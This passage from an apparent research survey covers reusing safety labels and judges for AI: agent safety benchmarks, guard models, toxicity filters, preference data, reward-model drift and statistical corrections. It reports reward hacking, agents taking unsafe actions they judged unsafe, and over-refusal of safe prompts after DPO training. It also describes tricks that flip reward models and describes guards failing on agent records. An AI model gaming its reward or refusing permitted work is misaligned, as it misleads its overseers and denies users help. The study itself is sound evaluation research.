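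Some of the change may also come from the wording, because the versions with tools named particular tools and the chat versions did not. Command R's rates are low partly because it often didn't call a tool, even for harmless requests, where it called one only 40% of the time. The models are also small or fairly old. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) used plain harmful requests and a tool that only retrieves information, and found a similar divergence in seven open-weight models, at a combined rate of 33.6%.

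Text scores can also help rank models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with a test of harmful answers in text. Across 19 models, the two safety scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. The interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97), but the result supports using a text score as a rough guide to which agents will comply with harmful requests.

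A good AgentHarm score does not guarantee good results on other tests of agent safety. Of the 18 models tested on all three main benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score but the second-worst score for resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. When asked to judge records of other agents' behaviour, it labelled only 4% of the harmless ones as harmless. AgentHarm scores also depend on how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model can look safe because it lacks the skill to finish the task.

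### Guards that see only the action

If refusals are unreliable, a company can put a guard model between the agent and its tools. The guard needs enough information to judge the action.

Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, wrote 24 scenarios in which a normally cautious action becomes harmful. In one, a file server is unusually busy, probably because of a scheduled backup job, and the sensible response is to log the event and wait for a person. Then a monitor shows that the process is encrypting thousands of files. Waiting is now dangerous, and the agent should stop the process.

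They tested three guards that saw only the proposed action and one LLM judge that also saw the state of the system:

| Guard | Harmful "cautious" actions caught | Obviously destructive actions caught | Correct actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pattern filter, action only | 0 of 24 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| Llama Guard 4, action only | 0 of 24 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| LLM judge with fixed policy, action only | 0 of 24 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 24 |
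| LLM judge, action and state | 24 of 24 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 24 |

The zeros follow largely from the design. "Log and wait" is right in one state and wrong in another, so a guard given only those words cannot distinguish the two cases. Choi and Kwon accept that the scenarios don't show how common such cases are, and they treat the fourth guard as an upper limit because it received the fact that determines the answer. The guards without context still caught most of the obviously destructive actions, so a label on the action alone is useful when the action is harmful in nearly any state.

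Labels on benchmark answers can go out of date in the same way. Choi and Kwon gave 12 models 351 multiple-choice safety dilemmas, then added a fact that made the original safe answer harmful. On average, models kept the old answer in 32.4% of the cases they had first answered correctly, compared with 15.1% for everyday questions without a safety element. Some of this persistence is reasonable suspicion of the new fact. When Choi and Kwon told seven of the models that the fact was unverified, the average rate of keeping the old answer rose from 25.0% to 44.4%. But when they asked three models directly about the consequence, the models correctly predicted the harm in 84.7% of the cases where they had kept the old answer.

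### The same fact in a judgement and in an action

A model that can predict harm may still take the harmful action, so testing its safety judgments can't replace observing its actions. To compare its judgments with its actions fairly, a test has to change only the relevant fact. *AgentBoundary* (2026) similarly requires benchmarks to keep the tools, state and available actions fixed while changing the facts that determine whether an action is permitted.

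Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, built 300 pairs of situations this way. In one pair, an agent is about to upload a file, and the only difference is whether the policy permits the transfer. Six models met each situation in three forms. They judged whether to allow the action, chose between taking it and stopping (a checkpoint), or continued the task freely. Sensitivity is how much the unsafe fact changes the response. For judgements,

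$$\text{sensitivity}=P(\text{block}\mid\text{unsafe})-P(\text{block}\mid\text{safe})$$

For the other two forms, it is the fall in the probability of taking the action. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Judgement | Checkpoint | Free continuation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
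| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |

GLM took 98.3% of the unsafe actions when left to continue. When asked for a verdict, it blocked only 59.4% of them, even though it had been given the relevant fact. The perfect score of Choi and Kwon's context-aware judge is therefore unlikely to hold in less clear-cut cases.

The judgements still carry some information about actions. Chen and colleagues divided the facts into four kinds, such as missing authorisation and explicit rules. Across the 24 combinations of model and kind, sensitivity in judgements had a rank correlation of 0.817 with sensitivity at the checkpoint and 0.470 with sensitivity in free continuation. Explicit rules carried over best in four models, which kept 55 to 80 points of sensitivity to them when acting freely, while DeepSeek and GLM kept less than six points.

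In another experiment, wording the choice as a checkpoint raised sensitivity in all six models, by 8 to 29 points. Developers could use such checkpoints to make agents safer, but a benchmark that uses them will overstate how carefully an agent acts without them. The experiment recorded only each model's first response, so it doesn't show whether an agent would notice its mistake later.

### Guard models on agents' records

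Guard models also perform poorly when the format changes. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested three guards built for chat, Llama Guard 3 and two versions of Qwen3Guard, on ATBench, a collection of records of agents' actions. Their F1 scores were between 7 and 10 out of 100. The smaller Qwen3Guard had scored between 66 and 86 on ordinary prompts and answers.

Pham and colleagues then took 1,000 labelled cases from public chat datasets and had a language model rewrite them in other formats, including conversations and agent records. After training on the rewritten cases, the smaller Qwen3Guard scored 66.4 on ATBench and lost at most about one point on any of the chat tests. Old text labels can therefore help train a guard for agents if someone first converts the cases into the new format. The conversion needs checking, because an added tool or permission could change which label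 is correct.

The improved score is also less impressive than it looks, because a guard can match it by flagging everything. Wang and colleagues found that always answering "unsafe" would score 69 on R-Judge, another benchmark of agent records, and beat five of the 21 models they tested. A buyer also needs to know how many harmless records a guard flags.

### The same answer for different users

Harm can depend on the user even when the chatbot has no tools. Advice to fast for a day is harmless for most healthy adults but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

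Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, used an LLM judge to score the same health and financial advice with and without a description of the user. Professionals wrote the descriptions, which covered people of low, medium and high vulnerability. On a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7, the typical score for highly vulnerable users fell from 5 to 3 when the description was included. For users of low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose slightly, so the label without context fitted them fairly well.

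Including some of the user's details in the question improved the chatbots' scores only a little. With up to five details, the scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the scores the judge gave without the description.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same scale to real conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They could build a user profile for 5,657 health conversations from what the user had told ChatGPT earlier. An LLM judge scored each conversation with and without the profile, and a score of 3 or less counted as high-risk.

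With the profile, the share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, for example from 29.3% to 44.4% in India. About a quarter of conversations that had seemed low-risk became high-risk. Fitness conversations changed most, by 26 to 30 points, because a training plan that suits most people can injure someone with a medical condition.

Random variation between two rounds of scoring would also move some conversations across the line, but it should move them in both directions. Scores fell about three times as often as they rose, so chance can't explain most of the change. The people in this sample had previously told ChatGPT about their health or circumstances, and their conversations were riskier than average even without the profiles, so the figures don't apply to all users.

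Neither study compared the scores given with user information to scores from doctors or other experts. A judge may lower its score just because a list of illnesses makes danger more salient, even if the advice has nothing to do with those illnesses. Rescoring some answers with a different user's profile would show how much of the change comes from this.

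## Toxicity and preference labels reused as training signals

If an LLM judge marks down good health advice just because the user has a long list of illnesses, the evaluation score is wrong. Training a chatbot on those scores also changes the advice it gives, because training makes high-scoring answers more common whether or not the scores are accurate.

Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are insulting, and a toxicity classifier catches 90 of them. The classifier works well as a measure, since it gives a rate of 9% when the true rate is 10%. The developer then trains the chatbot until it stops producing the kinds of answers the classifier flags. The ten insults the classifier missed are still there, so the same classifier that caught 90% of insults now catches none. If the chatbot starts to produce more insults of this kind, the real rate will rise while the measured rate stays at zero.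 Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score through flaws in the scoring.

### One tool as filter, labeller and grader

Developers and researchers have used Perspective API at several stages of building language models. Hartmann and colleagues describe how Google and DeepMind scored web text with it and removed the text it flagged before training. Other researchers used its scores as labels to train new classifiers or to build methods that steer models away from toxic text. Researchers then graded the results with benchmarks such as RealToxicityPrompts, which use Perspective scores.

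When the same tool filters a model's training data and scores its output, the scores don't reveal the tool's mistakes. Early versions of Perspective counted "I am a gay man" as toxic. A filter that does this removes harmless text about gay people, so the model learns less about them and writes about them less. Perspective then flags fewer of the model's sentences, and the loss looks like an improvement. If Perspective instead misses a coded antisemitic insult, the insult passes the filter, the model can learn it, and Perspective misses it again in the model's output.

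Each of these uses is well documented, but Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their account of a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence. They don't measure how much an error grows from one stage to the next. Detecting the errors requires a judgement that doesn't come from Perspective.

### Detoxified models in 2021

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) is one of the studies that used Perspective as a filter. The team trained a language model on web text and tried to make it less toxic in three ways. They removed training documents with high Perspective scores, rejected outputs that a second classifier flagged, and steered the model away from toxic wording during generation. They chose Perspective for the first step because it most closely matched the automatic test they would use later. They trained the second classifier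 on Civil Comments, which also has Jigsaw's labels.

Combining all three methods greatly reduced toxicity, as measured by Perspective. The original model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 87% of toxic prompts and 44% of non-toxic ones. With the combination, these figures fell to 8% and 1%.

Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model. People also found the detoxified models less toxic, so the training did more than lower the classifier's scores. But when a continuation from a strongly detoxified model still scored above 0.75, people usually considered it harmless. Among the outputs scoring above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

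This can happen even if the classifier is as accurate as before on each kind of text. Suppose it originally flags 100 toxic continuations and 25 harmless ones, so 20% of its flags are wrong. Training removes 95 of the toxic continuations but only 15 of the harmless ones. Now 10 of the remaining 15 flags are wrong, and a developer who keeps training to remove the remaining flagged continuations will mostly be removing harmless text.

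The filter also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, especially text by or about minorities. Its predictions deteriorated more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English (the dialect that the researchers associate with white Americans), although it had already been worse at the former. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets in the two dialects as prompts, Perspective and human raters gave different pictures of the continuations:

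| Model and measure | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original: at least one of 25 flagged by Perspective | 72% | 59% |
| Filtered: at least one of 25 flagged by Perspective | 22% | 14% |
| Original: average toxicity according to people | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered: average toxicity according to people | 0.02 | 0.04 |

A developer who looked only at Perspective's scores would conclude that the filtered model was still more toxic after African-American English prompts, and might filter more aggressively. The human ratings don't support that conclusion, but with only 100 continuations per cell, they can't rule out a difference of several percentage points.

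*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found similar damage in GPT-2 after detoxifying it with four methods that all relied on Civil Comments labels. One method raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Crowd workers agreed that all four methods reduced toxicity, but the quality of the models' continuations fell more when the prompt was in African-American English.

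Xu and colleagues used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from their test data, so their figures leave out harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly flags. A model trained on similar labels would probably do worst on those tweets. Their dialect comparison also relies on pairs of tweets that are supposed to have the same meaning in each dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) argues that researchers shouldn't use these pairs to study dialect bias. The people who wrote the second version of each tweet were told to change its vocabulary and formality as well. The result for identity words doesn't depend on the pairs, and Welbl and colleagues used a different set of tweets.

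These results cover models from 2019 to 2021, so they don't show how much today's chatbots have lost. Newer research on detoxification often doesn't help, because it still uses old models. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) retrained GPT2-XL, LLaMA2-7B, OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B, all from 2023 or earlier, on text rewritten to be less toxic. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* notes that audits have found dialect bias even in models with safety training, but those models could have learned it from ordinary web text rather than from toxicity labels.

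### Preference labels that record the lesser harm

Chatbot developers rely more on preference labels, which record a rater's choice between two answers. They usually turn these choices into a training signal with the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts each choice from the difference between the two answers' reward scores. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average penalty, $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model gave the chosen answer a 73% chance, and 1.31 if it gave that answer a 27% chance. Developers then train a chatbot to write answers with high scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

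This method does not require the chosen answer to be good. This matters for one of the most widely reused preference datasets, which Anthropic collected for an early chatbot. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how US crowd workers chatted with language models and compared two answers at each turn. The core dataset contains 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

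For helpfulness, workers asked for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model, for example into helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* answer. The conversation continued from that answer, so it tended to become more harmful with each turn. Anyone who trains a chatbot on the harmlessness data has to treat the other answer as the preferred one.

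Bai and colleagues had workers choose the more harmful answer in order to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but they believed that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They recommended that others have workers choose the better answer. The workers decided for themselves what counted as harmful, and on about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

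Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the result. They read 4,200 of the conversations that the dataset marks as the more harmless of two, and sorted them by what the model had actually said:

| What the preferred conversation contained | Share |
|---|---:|
| An acceptable response, such as a refusal or an explanation of the harm | 11.8% |
| An unhelpful response, such as nonsense or a failure to understand | 44.5% |
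| A harmful response | 43.7% |

The auditors labelled each conversation only once, so the exact shares depend on their judgement. The main finding doesn't mean that the crowd workers were careless. If one answer explains every step of a burglary and the other explains half of them, the second is less harmful, and the label becomes wrong only when someone reuses it to mean "harmless".

Some training methods treat preferred answers as examples to follow. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models in two steps. The models first learned to imitate the preferred answers, including nonsense and partial help with a burglary. They were then trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model.

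The training did make the models refuse unsafe prompts more often. GPT-2 refused 0.08% of them after training on the helpfulness data alone and 61% after training on the whole dataset. Its refusal rate on safe prompts also rose, from 0.1% to 34%. For safe prompts about discrimination, the rate depended heavily on the group mentioned. It was 92% for "African American" and 88% for "hispanic", but 30% for "young" and 20% for "older".

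Chehbouni and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of these "refusals" were probably apologies for not understanding. This fits the data, where confusion is the most common kind of preferred answer. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the provocative conversations, and "old" and "young" in the helpful ones, which may explain the group differences. But the words seem to explain only part of the problem. When the auditors removed every conversation whose prompt contained an identity word, GPT-2's refusal rate fell to 23% on safe prompts, but it also fell to 49% on unsafe ones. One of the other two models refused slightly more safe prompts than before.

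### Reward models and answers they have not seen

Even accurate preference labels describe only the answers that people compared. As training changes the chatbot, the reward model has to score new kinds of answers.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, measured this at Meta, which runs AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared answers by how engaging they were, so these are not safety labels, but the problem is the same. The company collected new comparisons as its chatbot changed and trained a reward model after each batch. This table shows how often each reward model picked the answer that annotators preferred in existing conversations:

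| Reward model's latest training data | September 2024 | October | November | December |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model was right on 56% to 62% of comparisons in batches collected after its training data. When annotators chatted with the characters live, accuracy on later batches was only 50% to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Disagreement among annotators can't explain most of the drop in the table, because reward models trained on the later batches got more than 72% of the same comparisons right.

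Adding new labels didn't make the reward models worse on old ones. The December model did slightly better on September's comparisons than the September model had. Nie and colleagues take this as evidence that the batches are consistent, and credit their decision to keep the annotation guidelines almost unchanged. The result is good evidence that the labels don't flatly contradict each other. But a large model can learn different rules for different kinds of conversation, so annotators' standards could have shifted along with the chatbot's answers without lowering these scores. Having annotators rejudge some of September's pairs in December would test this directly.

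Meta also clearly trained the twelfth version of its chatbot too hard on the scores. The reward model based on users' conversations scored it above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but a reward model based on internal test conversations did so in only 43.7%. With real users, one measure of engagement barely moved and the other fell by 2.9%. The new version also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

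Bai and colleagues had found the same kind of split in 2022. They trained one reward model on each half of their data, then trained a chatbot to score well on the first. The two models gave similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the first kept scoring the chatbot higher than the second did. This check catches a chatbot that exploits quirks of one half of the labels, but it misses errors common to both halves, such as a habit of preferring confident answers, because the same workers answered the same question in each.

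A deliberate search can find a reward model's quirks without training a chatbot. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes one method in which GPT-4o repeatedly rewords the parts of two answers that most affect their scores, until the reward model reverses its choice. Another method adds "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse answer and a warning to the better one. Because these methods look for failures, they don't show how often a reward model fails on ordinary text, but RLHF also searches for high scores and may find some of the same weaknesses.

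### Learning from another model's answers

A developer reusing a preference dataset could instead keep only the questions, let the new chatbot write its own answers, and label those. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared different sources of answers on six small models, using DPO and 10,000 safety questions. In one version, the model wrote several answers and a reward model picked the best and worst. In others, the preferred answer came from GPT-4o, from a larger open model or from the original dataset, and the rejected one came from the model itself.

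In a parallel experiment with general questions, the models scored about the same on general knowledge and reasoning but differed in safety. Models that learned from their own answers were the hardest to trick into harmful replies, while pairing a stronger model's answer with the model's own gave the worst results.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that an answer's source revealed its label. If GPT-4o wrote every preferred answer, a model can fit the labels by learning to sound like GPT-4o, without learning what makes an answer safe. In support of this, a simple classifier could easily separate preferred answers from rejected ones, and the models fitted the labels almost perfectly within a few training steps.

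A simpler explanation for some of the difference may be that GPT-4o's answer automatically counted as preferred, and nobody checked that it was the safer one. Letting a reward model choose from a pool of several models' answers worked better than automatic pairing, but not as well as using the model's own answers. The safety test was also small, with 100 harmful requests per model, and GPT-4o judged the responses.

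*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) makes a similar comparison for general ability in seven European languages. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on its own answers improved in 10 of 14 settings. When it trained on a different model's answers, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often disappeared. However, the average gains were close when the model trained on all seven languages together, at about 0.4 points with its own answers and 0.2 with the other model's. The other model was also only a third as large, so its answers may simply have been worse. The case for training on a model's own answers is much stronger for safety than for general ability.

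*CROCO* also reuses labels successfully across languages. Its reward model learned only from English preferences, but its choices improved the chatbots in most of the other languages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this works because the reward model compares only answers in the same language. If it scores every Danish answer two points too low, its choices between Danish answers stay the same. Because such errors are possible, its scores could not show whether a chatbot's Danish answers were worse than its English ones. LLM judges graded the open-ended answers, so the results don't show whether Danish readers would prefer the new ones.

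### Whether reward model benchmarks predict training results

Because training a chatbot is expensive, developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark of labelled comparisons. Whether that score predicts the quality of the trained chatbot depends on how they use the reward model.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores strongly predicted results for best-of-N sampling, in which a chatbot writes several answers and the reward model picks one. RLHF results also depended on whether the reward model and the chatbot came from the same model family, so the benchmark's top reward model may be the wrong choice for a particular chatbot. This difference makes sense because best-of-N only selects among the chatbot's existing answers, whereas RLHF changes how it answers. *RewardBench 2* also cites research by Razin and colleagues showing that a reward model needs to spread its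 scores out, because one that ranks every pair correctly but by tiny margins gives the chatbot little to learn from.

*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Their accuracy in choosing the right answer was only weakly related to the quality of the chatbots trained with them. A score that also required the right reasons predicted that quality much better, with a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark. A reward model that prefers the safer answer because it is longer is marked correct on that comparison, but it will teach a chatbot to write long answers. Most reward models give only a number, so developers can't check their reasons in this way.

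### When the majority depends on who was asked

A preference label can also point in the wrong direction for a new population. Suppose 80% of one group prefers answer A to answer B, but only 20% of another group does. If 70% of the raters come from the first group, the overall share preferring A is

$$0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2=0.62$$

If only 30% come from the first group, the share is 38%. The majority label changes from A to B, although nobody in either group has changed their mind.

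In the Bradley–Terry model, if a share $P$ of the raters prefers A, the difference between the two answers' scores that fits the votes best is

$$r(x,A)-r(x,B)=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

which is 0.49 for the first mix and −0.49 for the second. The reward model would learn the same 0.49 if there were no groups and everyone had a 62% chance of choosing A. Its score therefore can't reveal that the question divides people.

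Training can then turn a modest majority into a near-certainty. DPO has a setting, $\beta$, that limits how far the chatbot moves from its starting point, and both Chehbouni and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.1. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer at first, fitting the votes perfectly would make the odds of A

$$e^{0.49/0.1}\approx 134 \text{ to } 1$$

The chatbot would give answer A more than 99% of the time if trained on the first mix of raters and less than 1% of the time if trained on the second. Developers usually stop training before the fit is perfect, so real chatbots should be less extreme. But a chatbot trained on the first mix and released to people like those in the second would give 62% of them the answer they like less.

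We need data from many countries to measure how often real groups disagree this sharply. PRISM, a dataset published in 2024, has conversations with chatbots and ratings of their answers from about 1,500 people in 75 countries. That is enough to show that people differ, but an average of 20 people per country is too few to learn much about most countries.

Researchers have also used PRISM to test whether reward models can learn what each person prefers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checked whether such tests predict which reward models work best in practice. Rankings from the PRISM test had a rank correlation of 0.09 with results for best-of-N sampling and 0.14 with results after reinforcement learning. The paper's own benchmark had higher correlations, 0.26 and 0.37. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, and with so few, correlations of this size often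 arise by chance. A developer who wants to serve both groups in the example would learn more by asking people from each group to judge the trained chatbot's answers.

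## Testing a label in a new setting, and repairing it

Anyone who wants to reuse a label can test it by collecting a few hundred new human judgements in the new setting and checking how often the label agrees with them. Asking each group to judge the trained chatbot's answers is one example of this test. Choosing the right texts and question matters as much as collecting the judgements, because the wrong texts or a question about the wrong concept can make a useless label look good.

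### Seven steps

Suppose a company wants to score its customer-service chatbot with a toxicity classifier that another team trained on newspaper comments.

1. State the new claim. "The chatbot is safe" is too vague to test, but "fewer than 1% of its replies in June insulted the customer" is not. Salaudeen and colleagues also recommend deciding whether the claim is about something directly observable, such as how many replies contain a swear word, or about an abstract construct, such as respect.
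2. List what has changed since the original labelling. Here the type of text and the date have changed, and the concept has narrowed from toxicity to insults. If the company also trained the chatbot to score well on this classifier, it needs a different measure and can stop here.
3. Draw a random sample from the new setting. Replies that customers complained about are easy to collect, but they would contain far too many insults.
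4. Have suitable raters label the sample under the new definition, without seeing the classifier's scores. For insults, that means customers or people like them. For weapons instructions, it means specialists.
5. Count missed insults and false alarms separately for each group that the claim compares, such as replies in English and in German.
6. If the label combines several questions, test each one for differential item functioning (DIF), for example with the Mantel–Haenszel test.
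7. Decide, using a rule written down before anyone sees the results. The company might require the classifier to catch 80% of insults in both languages. A project that wants a language model to replace its raters can use one of the substitution tests described earlier.

Rare harms make the third step difficult. If 1% of replies are insulting, a random sample of 500 will contain only about five insults. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, suggest sampling more texts from the informative ranges of the classifier's scores, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The company could read 250 flagged and 250 unflagged replies and learn much more about the flags. But even if none of the 250 unflagged replies were insulting, the true rate among all unflagged replies could be as high as 1.2%, so the company still couldn't claim an overall rate below 1%.

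The fifth step is easy to skip when overall accuracy is high. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* reports that Perspective agreed with human labels on 92% of comments from Civil Comments, but wrongly flagged comments more often if they mentioned race or ethnicity. In an analysis that took such mentions into account, Perspective's labels showed comments with more likes as slightly less toxic, while the human labels showed no such relationship. The paper also reviewed 48 studies that used classifiers of this kind. Most reported the classifier's accuracy, but only one corrected its results for the errors.

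Comparing groups also takes more labels than people tend to expect. In Zhang and colleagues' study of chatbot safety in ten languages, two people checked 300 of the judge's labels, a reasonable number overall but only 30 per language. If a judge is right about 28 of 30 responses, its true accuracy in that language could be anywhere from about 79% to 98%.

### When harm is rarer than before

As the section on drift noted, fewer of a classifier's flags are right when harm is rarer, and a count of its flags can then be far too high. Take one with a sensitivity of 0.90, meaning that it flags 90% of harmful texts, and a specificity of 0.95, meaning that it leaves 95% of harmless texts alone. Its developers tested it on a dataset in which 30% of texts were harmful, and a website now uses it on comments of which 1% are. For every 10,000 texts, the results are:

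| | 30% harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful texts flagged | 2,700 | 90 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 350 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 88.5% | 15.4% |

The website would flag 5.85% of its comments and might conclude that it has nearly six times as much harmful content as it does. Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests for rare diseases, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in two steps. If $\theta$ is the true share of harmful texts, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the share that the classifier flags is

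$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}=\frac{0.0585+0.95-1}{0.95+0.90-1}=\frac{0.0085}{0.85}=1\%$$

The correction recovers the true rate only because the sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Suppose the website's users joke with each other in ways that the classifier mistakes for abuse, so that its specificity has fallen to 0.90 without anyone noticing. It now flags 10.8% of comments, and the formula, still using 0.95, gives an estimated true rate of 6.8%. The mistake can't be detected from the flag rate alone. The correction assumes measurement invariance between the two settings, so it can't be used to show that the label is invariant.

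Another possible correction applies the shares of flagged and unflagged texts that were harmful in the test dataset, 88.5% and 4.3%, to the website. This gives an estimate that 9.2% of the website's texts are harmful, even if the classifier's error rates haven't changed. The method can never give an estimate below 4.3%, even for a website with no flagged texts.

Wu and Resnick show that the choice of method depends on what stays the same in the new setting. The Rogan–Gladen formula suits a website where trolls arrive and post the usual insults, because harmful comments become more common but look the same as before. The other method suits a change in the mix of comments when people would still judge comments with the same score in the same way. It tends to understate changes, while the Rogan–Gladen formula tends to exaggerate them when its assumption fails. The formula can also return impossible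 values, such as −1.2% if the classifier in the example flagged only 4% of comments.

It is often unclear which assumption holds. Wu and Resnick had crowd workers label comments on news from August 2021, used the labels to calibrate Perspective, and estimated toxicity for each week of 2022. Different methods gave different estimates, though toxicity was consistently higher on YouTube (12.93%) than on Twitter (9.39%) or Reddit (7.75%). They found that a more accurate classifier makes the estimates less sensitive to a wrong assumption. Without new human labels, reporting the range from both methods is more honest than choosing one.

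### Combining a judge with 500 human labels

New human labels can replace some of these assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to combine a few human labels with many machine labels. The machine labels provide a first estimate, and the human labels show how much to correct it.

For example, an LLM judge flags 8% of a chatbot's 100,000 outputs as harmful. People relabel a random 500 of them. The judge flagged 42 of these and people flag 27. They disagree about 35, of which the judge alone flagged 25 and people alone flagged 10. The judge's rate in the sample is therefore 3 percentage points too high, and the corrected rate is

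$$8.0\%+\frac{27-42}{500}=8.0\%-3.0\%=5.0\%$$

The margin of error depends mainly on how much the disagreements vary. If each output counts as 1 when only people flag it, −1 when only the judge does, and 0 otherwise, the variance of these values is 0.0691. The 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0691}{500}+\frac{0.08\times0.92}{100{,}000}}=2.3\text{ percentage points}$$

This correction requires no assumption about the judge's accuracy. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a poor judge makes the interval wider but not wrong. It also warns that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the correction. If the company tuned the judge's prompt on the same 500 outputs, the judge would probably agree with people more often on those outputs than on others, and the correction would be too small.

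In this example, the company would have gotten a slightly better estimate by ignoring the judge. The 500 human labels alone give 5.4%, plus or minus 2.0 points. When harm is rare, the original method helps only if, roughly, the judge and people disagree on fewer outputs than people flag. Here they disagree on 35 and people flag 27. If they disagreed on only 10, the method's margin would fall to about 1.2 points.

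*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much weight to give the judge. A weight of 0 ignores it and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight here is about 0.38. The same data give these results:

| Method | Estimated harmful share | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 8.0% | 0.2 |
| 500 human labels alone | 5.4% | 2.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.0% | 2.3 |
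| PPI++ | 5.2% | 1.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.7% | 3.7 |

The uncorrected result has by far the smallest margin of error but is probably the furthest from the truth. Its margin covers only the random choice of outputs, not the judge's mistakes.

The Rogan–Gladen correction does badly here because it estimates the judge's sensitivity from only 27 harmful outputs and then divides by a number well below 1. But it can use human labels from another setting if the judge's error rates carry over. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the share of positive cases differs between the human-labelled data and the new data. In the earlier example, where 30% of texts in the old dataset and 1% of those on the website were harmful, the old human labels would move the website's estimate only from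 5.85% to 5.35%. A project with a random human-labelled sample from the new setting should use PPI++, and one with only old labels may have to rely on Rogan–Gladen.

Lee and colleagues also compare their use of the Rogan–Gladen correction with human labels alone. With a fixed number of human labels and unlimited free judge labels, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed about 0.85 on both to help at all. Even at 0.95, it helps only if the true share is between about 6% and 94%, and many kinds of harm are rarer than that. None of the seven judges they tried was good enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's choices between chatbot answers, though one was good enough on an easier benchmark.

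Judge labels also cost money. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports that its reference labels cost about 16 times as much as a judge's scores. At that ratio, the 100,000 judge labels in the example would cost as much as 6,250 reference labels, and those reference labels alone would give a margin of about half a point. But specialists' labels may cost far more than 16 times as much as a judge's, and a company that already runs the judge on every output pays nothing extra to use its labels here.

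### One correction for two chatbots

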